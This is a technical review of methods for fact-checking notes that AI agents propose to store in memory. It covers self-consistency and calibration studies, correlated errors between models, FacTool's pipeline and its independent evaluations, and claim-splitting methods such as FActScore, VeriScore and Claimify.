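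Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeated in all 16 of its answers to a question. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. They also tested how well different methods separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A method that measures disagreement in meaning between answers scored 82–92% on errors that varied and 36–54% on repeated ones. This drop was almost inevitable, because repeated errors by definition involve no disagreement. The probability-of-true method doesn't depend on agreement, so its fall from 67–85% to 53–75% is more informative.

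Ding asked gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, each science question 50 times. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. In a smaller test with ten answers per question, the corresponding error rates were 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates would be lower on easier questions. A few of the official answers may be wrong, and some of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format, because the OpenAI models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained.

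### How far to trust stated confidence

Some newer models are well calibrated, but others are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how leading models answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the simpler condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two were better calibrated than the human tester, but several did worse than someone would by guessing at random and honestly reporting the odds. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

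A gate can still work if the model's only problem is overconfidence, because a developer could use labelled examples to find that claims the model rates at 98% are right 82% of the time, and adjust the number. This doesn't help if the model is as confident in false claims as in true ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. That task is unusual, and models may be better at judging what they know about ordinary facts. On research mathematics, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62% chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures but resolved only 10% of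 them.

Ding also compared the three kinds of signal on 50 science questions. Their rank correlations with correctness (1 is perfect, 0 is no relationship) were 0.31 for agreement between samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "true". The sample was too small to rank the methods, but none was close to reliable enough to use alone.

### Asking a second model

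A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

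In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the entailment task itself, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, the nine votes were therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.

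*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent ones. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Combining leading models with small open ones made the errors more independent, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three leading models' vote (93.3%) because the small models were wrong far more often.

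Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B also repeatedly gave that answer on only 9.6%. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a short list, so they had more ways to differ, and the figure excludes questions on which Llama gave that wrong answer only some of the time. Still, this suggests that a second model can expose many repeated errors about trivia and school science. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also treats consensus as a useful check on reasoning when the models' errors are not closely correlated. A developer can measure how often two models share errors by running both on a few hundred labelled notes from the agent's own work and counting the false notes that both accept.

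### Judging one's own output

Using the same model to write and check a note creates further problems. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible and could judge smaller models' answers more easily. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), found that models favoured their own writing more strongly the better they could recognise it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early measurements of this preference did not separate bias from answer quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right.

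A model can be too lenient when checking factual claims even if it doesn't recognise the writing as its own. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. The marker passed a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. This problem is most severe when a model checks its own notes, because the checker has all the same false beliefs as the writer.

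Models also miss errors they have the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from someone else. Models often corrected the error in someone else's text but missed it in their own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A gate can probably avoid much of this problem by putting the note in a fresh prompt and presenting it as someone else's claim. That would not help if the model itself holds the false belief, because it would accept the claim from anyone.

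### Where self-checks are useful

Self-checks are cheap. Zhou and Lin put the cost of their small models' calls at about a thousandth of a cent per claim, and considered finding a trusted reference the main expense. A self-check also works without a search engine or database. Sampling can be cheap too. Manakul and colleagues' scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings when they used 20 samples, and 0.76 when they used only four.

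Self-checks are best suited to facts about the world that the model itself supplied during a task, such as a date or a citation it may have made up. They can also catch claims that contradict themselves. Zhou and Lin's models accepted about 1% of such claims without a reference and 14% with one, perhaps because the reference led them to focus on matching the claim to the text. Without a reference, the models also rejected 45% of the true claims in that test, so deleting every note that fails a self-check would lose many good ones. It is better to treat a failed self-check as a reason to look for evidence.

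Self-checks are almost useless for private facts such as the tenant's lease, because repeating the question only produces more guesses or refusals. ConsistencyGate, a later method, also samples repeatedly but gives the model the source each time, so it tests whether the note is faithful to the source.

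## FacTool step by step

Ju and colleagues suggested FacTool for screening agents' exchanges. As Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) describe in *FacTool*, it gets outside evidence by searching the web for general facts, running code to check programs and sums, and looking up citations in Google Scholar. They designed it to check chatbots' answers, but a candidate memory is also a short text made up of claims, so an admission gate could put the memory through the same five stages.

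### One note through the five stages

Suppose an agent proposes to store the note "Graham Neubig is a professor at MIT". Neubig, one of FacTool's developers, was at Carnegie Mellon University. The documentation for GAIR-NLP's *FacTool* software package shows how the tool checks this sentence with GPT-4 as the model.

The first step is claim extraction, in which the program prompts the model to list every claim in the text in fewer than 15 words each, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. The Neubig note contains a single claim and comes out unchanged. Longer texts produce many overlapping claims. In the prompt's example, three sentences about the tennis player Tomas Berdych become seven claims, including one that he reached the Monte Carlo Masters final and another that he reached it for the first time.

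The model then writes two web searches for each claim, a step called query generation. For Neubig, it wrote "Graham Neubig current position" and "Is Graham Neubig a professor at MIT?" The first is more useful because it leaves out MIT, so it can find his real employer even if nobody has written online that he does not work at MIT.

In the tool-querying stage, the software sends both searches to Serper, a paid service that returns Google results. As evidence, it collects the snippets that Google shows under each result and their web addresses. The Neubig searches produced ten snippets. Three described him as an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, and two described his research without naming an employer. Four were only notices that a page lacked one of the search words. The last came from a video of a talk and read "MIT Embodied Intelligence ... About the speaker: Graham ...", which a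 careless reader might take as support for the claim.

The model receives the claim and the snippets, then writes its reasoning, any error it found, a corrected claim, and a verdict of "true" or "false". Here it answered "false" and corrected MIT to Carnegie Mellon. A gate could then reject the note or propose the corrected version.

The verdict prompt lets the model consult the evidence "if needed", so the model can still fall back on its own knowledge. The prompt also asks for several pieces of evidence before the model calls a claim false, but sets no such condition for calling one true. It offers no option for insufficient evidence, so the model would have to choose between true and false even for a private fact such as the tenant's lease date.

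### Code, arithmetic and citations

For code, FacTool treats a whole function as one claim. The model writes three test inputs and three solutions of its own to the same problem. FacTool runs the function and the model's solutions on each input, and takes the majority output of the solutions as the expected output. The function passes if it gives the expected output for every input.

Chern and colleagues' paper includes a function meant to count how many times the digit 7 appears in multiples of 11 or 13 below a limit. The function instead counted the multiples that contain a 7, so it counted 77 once rather than twice. With a limit of 100, it returned 2 instead of 3. GPT-4's three solutions all returned 3, so FacTool rejected the function. With ChatGPT as the model, two of the three solutions made the same mistake as the function, so the majority vote accepted it. A vote among solutions from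 one model therefore has the same weakness as repeated self-checks.

For arithmetic, the model lists each calculation in a text with its stated answer and writes a line or two of Python to test it. The software runs the code and bases the verdict on the output, so the model doesn't have to do the sum itself, but the check is only reliable if the model writes the right test. GAIR-NLP's example is a grocery bill of $7,023,116 with a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. Running the code showed that the fee of $1,755,779 was correct but the stated total of $8,779,902 was wrong. It is $1,000 too high.

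For citations, the model extracts the title, authors and year of each work mentioned. The software searches Google Scholar for the title and compares the record it finds with the citation. The title and year must match exactly, ignoring capitalization, and the model judges whether all the cited authors appear in the record. FacTool marks the citation as false if any of these three checks fails.

### The test on 233 claims

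Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on general knowledge using 50 ChatGPT answers to questions from sources such as Quora. ChatGPT extracted the claims from these answers, and the researchers labelled 177 true and 56 false. They compared FacTool with two self-checks by the same model, one prompted with three worked examples and the other with none.

The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's precision and recall for true claims. With GPT-4, FacTool had a recall of 85.31%, so it passed 151 of the 177 true claims (0.8531 × 177). Its precision was 93.21%, so it passed 162 claims in total (151 / 0.9321), including 11 false ones. The last column gives the published F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

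| Model and method | False claims passed (of 56) | True claims rejected (of 177) | False share of passed claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, self-check without examples | 40 | 17 | 20.0% | 84.88 |
| ChatGPT, self-check with three examples | 38 | 33 | 20.9% | 80.23 |
| ChatGPT, FacTool | 13 | 47 | 9.1% | 81.25 |
| GPT-4, self-check without examples | 26 | 27 | 14.8% | 84.99 |
| GPT-4, self-check with three examples | 22 | 25 | 12.6% | 86.61 |
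| GPT-4, FacTool | 11 | 26 | 6.8% | 89.09 |

With GPT-4, FacTool let through half as many false claims as the better self-check and rejected only one more true claim. With ChatGPT, it let through 13 false claims, compared with 40 for the self-check without examples, but it rejected 47 true claims, compared with 17 for the self-check.

Chern and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that ChatGPT did better with the self-check than with FacTool. F1 is a poor guide here because three-quarters of the claims were true. A gate that accepted all 233 claims would score 86.3%, higher than ChatGPT scored with any method. If F1 is calculated for detecting false claims instead, ChatGPT scores 36% with the self-check and 59% with FacTool. Which method is better for a memory store depends on whether saving a false note does more harm than losing a true one.

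The test was also small. Even if the 56 false claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval for FacTool's false-admission rate with GPT-4 would run from about 11% to 32%. They were not fully independent, since many came from the same answers.

### Why looking up a record works better

FacTool did better on the tasks with more definite evidence. The next table compares FacTool with the three-example self-check, both using GPT-4, with counts again calculated from the published precision and recall. The programming problems came from HumanEval, a standard coding test, and the arithmetic from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with very large numbers.

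| Items checked | Wrong items passed: FacTool / self-check | Correct items rejected: FacTool / self-check |
|---|---|---|
| General claims | 11 / 22 of 56 | 26 / 25 of 177 |
| Programs | 12 / 33 of 53 | 6 / 4 of 111 |
| Calculations | 0 / 13 of 38 | 5 / 8 of 246 |
| Citations | 0 / 96 of 153 | 3 / 4 of 33 |

The figures behind two of these rows do not fully agree. The paper lists 109 correct programs and 55 faulty ones, but its scores fit 111 and 53. The reported accuracy for the citation self-check also does not fit a test of 186 citations, though the precision, recall and F1 match the counts above.

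On citations, FacTool's F1 was 95.24 and the self-check's was 36.71. These scores exaggerate the difference in skill, because 153 of ChatGPT's 186 citations were wrong, and a check that passes many false items has low precision when most items are false. With the same error rates, the self-check's F1 would have been about 85 if the citations had had the general-knowledge test's mix of true and false. The false-admission rate, which is the share of wrong citations a check passed, is a fairer comparison. It was zero for FacTool and 63% for the self-check.

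An invented citation is hard to catch with a self-check. The title sounds like a real paper and the authors often work in the right field, so the citation looks like many that the model saw in training. Google Scholar holds records with the same three fields as the citation, and checking them mostly means matching text. If Scholar has no matching record, the citation is probably wrong, because Scholar covers most published research. If a general claim is missing from a few search snippets, that is much weaker evidence against it. A snippet may also be undated or cover only part of the claim, so the model has to work out how the two are related.

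Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 therefore raised FacTool's F1 less on citations (3.4 points) than on general claims (7.8 points). An agent's notes can sometimes be checked against a record too, as citations are against Scholar. For example, a gate could compare a note about a meeting time with the calendar entry.

A lookup can still fail if it finds the wrong record. One citation in GAIR-NLP's documentation is *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques* by Han, Kamber and Pei, 2011, a real and widely used textbook. The Scholar search returned a 2013 work with a similar title by S. Agarwal, and FacTool marked the title, authors and year as wrong. In the same run, it correctly rejected a citation that gave Kamber and Pei as the authors of a paper by Jordan and Mitchell. A match also shows only that a work exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it.

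### Where FacTool goes wrong

FacTool made some errors even when its search had found the evidence it needed. With GPT-4, it accepted the false claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. One search snippet gave Jupiter's density as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre and Saturn's as 0.687, and another identified Saturn as the least dense planet in the solar system. GPT-4 wrote that both snippets supported the claim.

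ChatGPT often made the opposite error, which Chern and colleagues give as the main reason for its low score. It rejected the statement that Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice because the statement did not mention that she was the first Latina on the court. It also denied that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, while citing evidence that a man in San Francisco had created it. The Sotomayor error would be especially damaging in a memory gate, because almost every short note leaves out something a search will find.

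Conflicting figures caused further mistakes. FacTool rejected the claim that Jupiter's density is 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre because one snippet gave 1.326 and another 1.33, although the model's explanation included rounding as a possible reason for the difference. Chern and colleagues count this as an error. FacTool also rejected the claim that a digital artwork sold for $69 million, because the price was $69.3 million, but they count that rejection as a success. Both claims are correct to the number of digits given, so at least one of the "false" claims in the test is false only on a strict reading.

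Another published success rests on weak evidence. FacTool rejected an obesity rate of 26.9% for Ireland after finding one snippet that gave 23% and another that gave 18%. The model overlooked the 23% and relied on the 18%. The claim may well have been false, but these snippets did not establish the actual rate. FacTool handled conflicting evidence better when it checked whether Argentina had won the football World Cup since 1986. Some snippets predated Argentina's 2022 victory and others reported it, and GPT-4 correctly relied on the newer ones.

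Vague claims are hard to check whatever the evidence. Chern and colleagues labelled "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world" false, but FacTool passed it. Its search had found that manufacturers make about three billion a year and that Americans eat most of them. Whether that counts as "all over the world" depends on how the phrase is interpreted. A gate could avoid the problem only by requiring a more specific note.

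When checking arithmetic, GPT-4 sometimes wrote code with the wrong tolerance. One answer gave 60,444,034 / 12 as 5,037,002.83, which is correct to two decimal places, but FacTool rejected it because the code required agreement to within a billionth. GPT-4 had allowed a difference of up to 0.01 for a sum of money in another answer, and the same tolerance would have been enough here.

More seriously, correct calculations can still lead to a wrong answer. One question asked for the price of 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. ChatGPT applied the full price to all of them and arrived at $26,823,825 instead of $21,459,061. FacTool passed every step because 5,364,765 × 5 is 26,823,825. If an agent stored that total in memory, checking the multiplication would not reveal that it had multiplied the wrong numbers.

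FacTool also tested that answer in a way that could not fail. The solution contained the expression 2x + 16,094,295 for an unknown total. GPT-4's code set x to 5, calculated the result and compared it with the same number, already written into the code. Python printed "True", but the test did not check the price of the glasses.

The failures in code had similar causes. FacTool passed a function that miscounted capital vowels because all three test words were in lower case. It passed another that converted zero to binary incorrectly because all of the model's own solutions contained the same mistake. For citations, FacTool requires exact matches, so it rejected a real paper on MDMA-assisted therapy over a difference in the title. The researchers also report that it wrongly rejected the full author list for the paper that introduced GPT-2.

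### Tests by other researchers

Chern and colleagues chose the prompts, labelled the claims and built the tool, so independent tests are important. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) built a harder set from 94 ChatGPT answers chosen because they were likely to contain errors, including hallucinations that users had posted on Twitter. Ten annotators with fact-checking experience labelled 661 checkable claims. They found 472 true and 159 false, and could not decide the other 30 even after searching by hand.

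FacTool's method, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and web search, missed 38% of the false claims in this benchmark and rejected 26% of the true ones. Its F1 on false claims was 0.46, while calling every claim false would have scored 0.33. The best result was 0.63, from Factcheck-GPT, a GPT-4 checker built by the benchmark's developers. It caught 80% of the false claims, but only 52% of the claims it called false were false.

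The annotations help explain why false claims are harder to check. The researchers ran an automatic search for each claim and gave the annotators five passages from the results. More than half of the passages were irrelevant. By the researchers' counts, the passages were not enough to decide 125 of the 472 true claims (26%) and 76 of the 159 false ones (48%). People who write about a subject usually state what is true and have no reason to deny an error a chatbot has just made up.

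Models also had trouble using the evidence. When ChatGPT judged whether a passage supported a claim, refuted it or was irrelevant, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 61% for a much smaller model trained on entailment. With a separate category for partial support, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 37%, and its F1 for recognising a refutation was only about 0.1. These are 2023 models, but the result fits the Jupiter example, in which GPT-4 misread a snippet that refuted the claim.

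Several of the same researchers later tested FacTool on its own 233 claims using *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a framework for comparing fact-checkers. They gave each fact-checker the same ready-made claims, so the test covered the search and verdict but not claim extraction. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, FacTool accepted 16% of the false claims and rejected 41% of the true ones. In Chern and colleagues' own test with ChatGPT, which runs on a version of the same model, the figures were 23% and 27%.

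*FIRE* (2024), which presents a later checker, tested FacTool with the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on claims from the same collection. The table shows FacTool's error rates across the three papers, calculated from the recall they report for true and false claims.

| Tested by | Model | False-admission rate | Wrongful-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues | ChatGPT | 23% | 27% |
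| Chern and colleagues | GPT-4 | 20% | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 9% | 62% |
| *FIRE* | GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 32% |
| *FIRE* | GPT-4o | 34% | 19% |

No later test matched the combination of low error rates that Chern and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Llama 3 8B let the fewest false claims through, but only because it rejected most of the true ones as well. GPT-4o passed more false claims than its smaller version, so a stronger model did not always make FacTool safer. Results may vary partly because search results change and a claim labelled in 2023 can go out of date. The prompts may also suit some models better than others.

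FacTool did even worse on FELM-WK, a set of 532 claims about world knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, it accepted 46% of the false claims and rejected 38% of the true ones. Its F1 on false claims was 0.43, the same score it would have got by calling every claim false.

In *OpenFactCheck*, Wang and colleagues also used FacTool with GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge new answers from Llama 2 and GPT-4, and it accepted 89–94% of the claims. They conclude that more than 90% of the claims that models make in answer to open questions are correct. This is hard to reconcile with their tests on labelled claims, where the same setup accepted only 59–74% of the true ones. The new answers may have contained easier claims, or the settings may have differed. Either way, the error rates from one set of claims do not apply to another, and the 90% figure depends on a checker that makes many mistakes.

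Wang and colleagues spent about $15 checking 765 claims with FacTool and GPT-3.5-Turbo, or about two cents per claim. The run took half an hour because FacTool processes many claims at once. Factcheck-GPT cost about $40 for the same claims and took almost eight hours. Both cost far more than a self-check by small models.

### Maintenance and successors

FacTool is still available, but its package shows no sign of active maintenance. GAIR-NLP's documentation for version 0.1.3 lists only two model options, "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4". It also includes instructions for installing FacTool through ChatGPT's plugin store, which OpenAI closed in 2024. To use FacTool in an admission gate today, a developer would have to update the code and retest the prompts with a current model.

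Other software reuses parts of FacTool. In OpenFactCheck, claim extraction, search and verdict are interchangeable, so a developer could combine FacTool's verdict stage with another system's search. *OpenFactCheck* (Iqbal, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper with the same short title, announced the software's release as a Python library and a web service.

Researchers still use FacTool for comparison. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) includes it with three other existing checkers, Factcheck-GPT, SAFE and FIRE. *DeepFact* (2026) leaves it out and compares newer checkers with general research agents, which plan a series of searches and read web pages before they answer.

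No single program has replaced FacTool, but many of its successors have dropped the fixed pair of searches. SAFE runs searches one after another for each claim. In FIRE, the model decides after each step whether it can give a verdict or needs another search, which avoids unnecessary searches on easy claims. In *FIRE*'s cost comparison, checking 559 claims with GPT-4o cost about $28 with FacTool and $4 with FIRE. SAFE was more accurate than FacTool on the claims from FacTool's test when both used GPT-4o. It passed 23% of the false claims, compared with FacTool's 34%, and rejected 12% of the true ones, compared with 19%.

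Finding good evidence is still difficult for newer systems. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, not including FacTool, on four collections of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when passages chosen by human annotators replaced the evidence a system had found. The relative ranking of the winner and runner-up from a 2025 fact-checking competition also varied with the collection and the measure. A developer choosing a successor to FacTool therefore needs to test candidates on notes from their own agent.

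## Splitting a memory into claims that can be checked

FacTool's later stages check only the claims that its first stage extracts. If the extractor leaves out a false statement or changes its meaning, no search will catch the error. FacTool's published error rates don't include such mistakes, because Chern and colleagues labelled only the claims that ChatGPT had extracted. They tested extraction separately on 100 summaries whose claims people had already written out, but three of their four measures count shared words, so the scores barely change when a claim loses a "not" or a "for now".

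### Why split a note at all

A sentence often contains several claims, and some of them may be false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied biographies that ChatGPT wrote and found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence. About 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims it did not. A gate that accepts or rejects such a sentence as a whole must either store the unsupported claims or discard the supported ones.

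A checker can also miss the false part of a claim. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), when the evidence strongly supports two of a claim's three assertions, that support can outweigh a contradiction of the third. Similarly, the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that multi-part statements were accepted on partial evidence when the splitter had left them whole. Splitting also lets a gate check each part against the right source, such as a calendar for a date and an email for somebody's role.

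### Three methods on one note

Suppose an agent proposes to store this note: "Maya and Priya met the Lisbon client on 4 May 2026. The meeting was a triumph. She is running the project until September." The second sentence is an opinion. The third applies only until September, and "she" could mean either woman.

FActScore, a method from Min and colleagues, splits a text into sentences and prompts a model to break each one into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The text's score is the share of these facts that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports.

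Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that much ordinary writing contains statements nobody could check. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions, advice and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place or identity needed to identify it. The model receives up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names.

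Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, uses three prompts in turn. The first removes unverifiable content. The second has the model check for ambiguity and judge whether readers who saw the surrounding text would probably agree on one meaning. If not, Claimify labels the whole sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and discards it. The third splits what remains into claims, with square brackets around any context that the sentence only implied.

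A model that followed each method's instructions would produce something like this:

| Sentence | FActScore | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and Priya met the Lisbon client on 4 May 2026. | Maya met the Lisbon client. Priya met the Lisbon client. The meeting was on 4 May 2026. | Maya and Priya met the Lisbon client on 4 May 2026. | Maya met the Lisbon client on 4 May 2026. Priya met the Lisbon client on 4 May 2026. |
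| The meeting was a triumph. | The meeting was a triumph. | No claim | No claim |
| She is running the project until September. | She is running the project. She is running it until September. | Priya is running the Lisbon project until September 2026. | No claim (ambiguous) |

FActScore leaves "she" unexplained and omits the time limit from one of its claims. The pronoun did little harm in FActScore's original use, where claims were checked against a known person's Wikipedia page, but it makes the claim useless as a web search. VeriScore keeps the time limit but replaces "she" with a name that the sentence doesn't establish, and the name could equally have been Maya. Claimify avoids this problem by dropping the sentence, though a gate could return the sentence to the writer model with a request for a name. If the conversation had mentioned that Maya was about to go on leave, Claimify would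 probably return "Priya is running the [Lisbon] project until September [2026]".

VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim suits web search better than personal memory. Song and colleagues' annotators criticised a rival method, SAFE, for extracting personal experiences such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." The paper also includes a student's account of a geometry test. One method extracted the student's school year from it, and the other extracted nothing. A personal agent needs to remember facts like these, and it can check them against the conversation. A user's tastes are worth storing too. A developer adapting VeriScore would have to make it treat anything in the conversation as verifiable and rewrite opinions as statements about who holds them.

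### What a good claim needs

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a set of claims by three properties. The text must entail every claim. Together, the claims must cover everything verifiable in the text and leave out the rest. Each claim must make sense without the surrounding text. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, add minimality, meaning a claim should include no more context than it needs to stand alone.

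Software can estimate some of these properties. To measure coverage, *DecMetrics* (2025) joins the claims back together and uses an entailment model to calculate the probability that they support the original text. This reverses the first test, in which the note must entail each claim. A splitter that returned only "Maya met the Lisbon client" would pass the first test but fail the coverage test.

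The properties conflict with one another, especially when a claim needs context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a guest, John Smith, who supports government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject the claim even though it matched what he said on the podcast. In another of their examples, a page about a building architect supports the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", although the original sentence was about the political adviser Stephen Miller.

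Adding context fixes both claims, but the added context may be wrong. In the Lisbon note, replacing "she" with "Priya" makes the claim easy to check, but also makes it false if "she" meant Maya. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise Gunjal and Durrett's method for relying on a model's own knowledge to decide which person a name refers to. That is even less reliable for private individuals. Added context also makes a claim harder to support. If the longer claim entails the shorter one, evidence too weak to support the shorter one can't support the longer one either.

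A splitter can also change the wording of a claim. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells its splitter to reproduce claims verbatim, because a model may silently correct an error as it paraphrases. In a memory gate, the corrected claim would pass, and the agent would then store the original note with the error still in it. But verbatim copying leaves pronouns in place. The splitter could instead keep the original words and mark anything it adds, as Claimify does with brackets, so that the gate can check the additions separately.

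Metropolitansky and Larson show that splitting has no natural stopping point, so minimality does not mean making claims as small as possible. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits sensibly into one claim per state, but it also implies "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

One proposal is to add context to a claim only where it would change the verdict. To test this, a program writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. "The court" in a claim about the 2000 Florida recount needs no explanation by this standard, because only one court could be meant.

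### How splitting goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. One method, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. SAFE builds on FActScore's splitting prompt. The error rates below are calculated from their published scores, and the last column uses their Google Search results.

| Method | Claims the text did not entail | Verifiable details missed | Unverifiable details included | Claims whose verdict changed with more context |
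|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 0.8% | 43.9% | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.6% | 73.8% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 7.8% | 80.5% | 13.0% |

VeriScore rarely adds details that aren't in the source, but it misses more than two-fifths of the details that a gate could have checked. If the gate then stores the original note, those details enter memory unchecked. Claimify has the best balance between adding and missing details, but its developers ran the test and used the same model, GPT-4o, to extract the claims and to judge them. They disagreed with GPT-4o's entailment judgements on five of the 80 claims they labelled by hand.

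VeriScore did much better in Song and colleagues' own comparison. Three annotators chose its claims over SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. They looked for lists with plenty of verifiable content and little else, but did not count what each list had missed. SAFE can also discard good claims. Its full version includes a relevance check, which removed 11% of the 211 claims Song and colleagues tried it on. More than half of the removed claims were relevant.

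Lost qualifiers are harder to count. In an analysis of 30 examples, *WiCE* (2023) found a missing intermediate clause in 16.7% and excessive splitting in 13.3%. Song and colleagues trained a small open model to imitate GPT-4's extraction, but it sometimes dropped small words and made claims less specific. In an example from *MixGR* (2024), a splitter changed a measurement of "1.6 ± 1.6" to "1.6 · 1.6", which lost the range of uncertainty.

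The same splitter also invented an answer to a question. The question asked what bigger ocean waves cause "a greater extent of", and the splitter produced the claim that they cause a greater extent of erosion. This could easily happen in a conversation, where a user's question might be stored as a fact. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original text does not support. That would remove the erosion claim, but it would not detect details the splitter has left out.

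More recent figures are better, at least for one kind of text. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits that found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three did not split far enough, two left a reference unresolved and one contained an uninformative claim. None invented or omitted anything. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by an average of 0.07. A small change of meaning may matter more in memory, where an error may consist only of confusing a plan with an activity.

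Splitting a text too finely can also produce trivial or repeated claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had turned a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Elsewhere, SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number." According to *Core* (2024), vague, trivial or repeated claims inflate the share of a text that appears to be supported.

The false note about Graham Neubig scores 75% when split into four claims, because only the last is false: "Graham Neubig is a person", "Graham Neubig is a professor", "MIT is a university" and "Graham Neubig works at MIT". A gate that accepted notes scoring 70% or more would store it. People also prefer somewhat larger claims than models produce. When Min and colleagues' annotators revised a model's atomic facts, they merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%.

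### Does splitting improve verdicts?

Some studies have found that splitting makes a checker more accurate, while others have found that it makes it less accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2025) set out to explain this disagreement in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, still calls the evidence "explicitly mixed". It found no criterion in the literature that would guarantee a split preserves the truth of the original claim.

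*MiniCheck* (2024) tested the simplest rule, under which a claim passes only if all its parts pass. Splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, but it made checking two to four times as expensive. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

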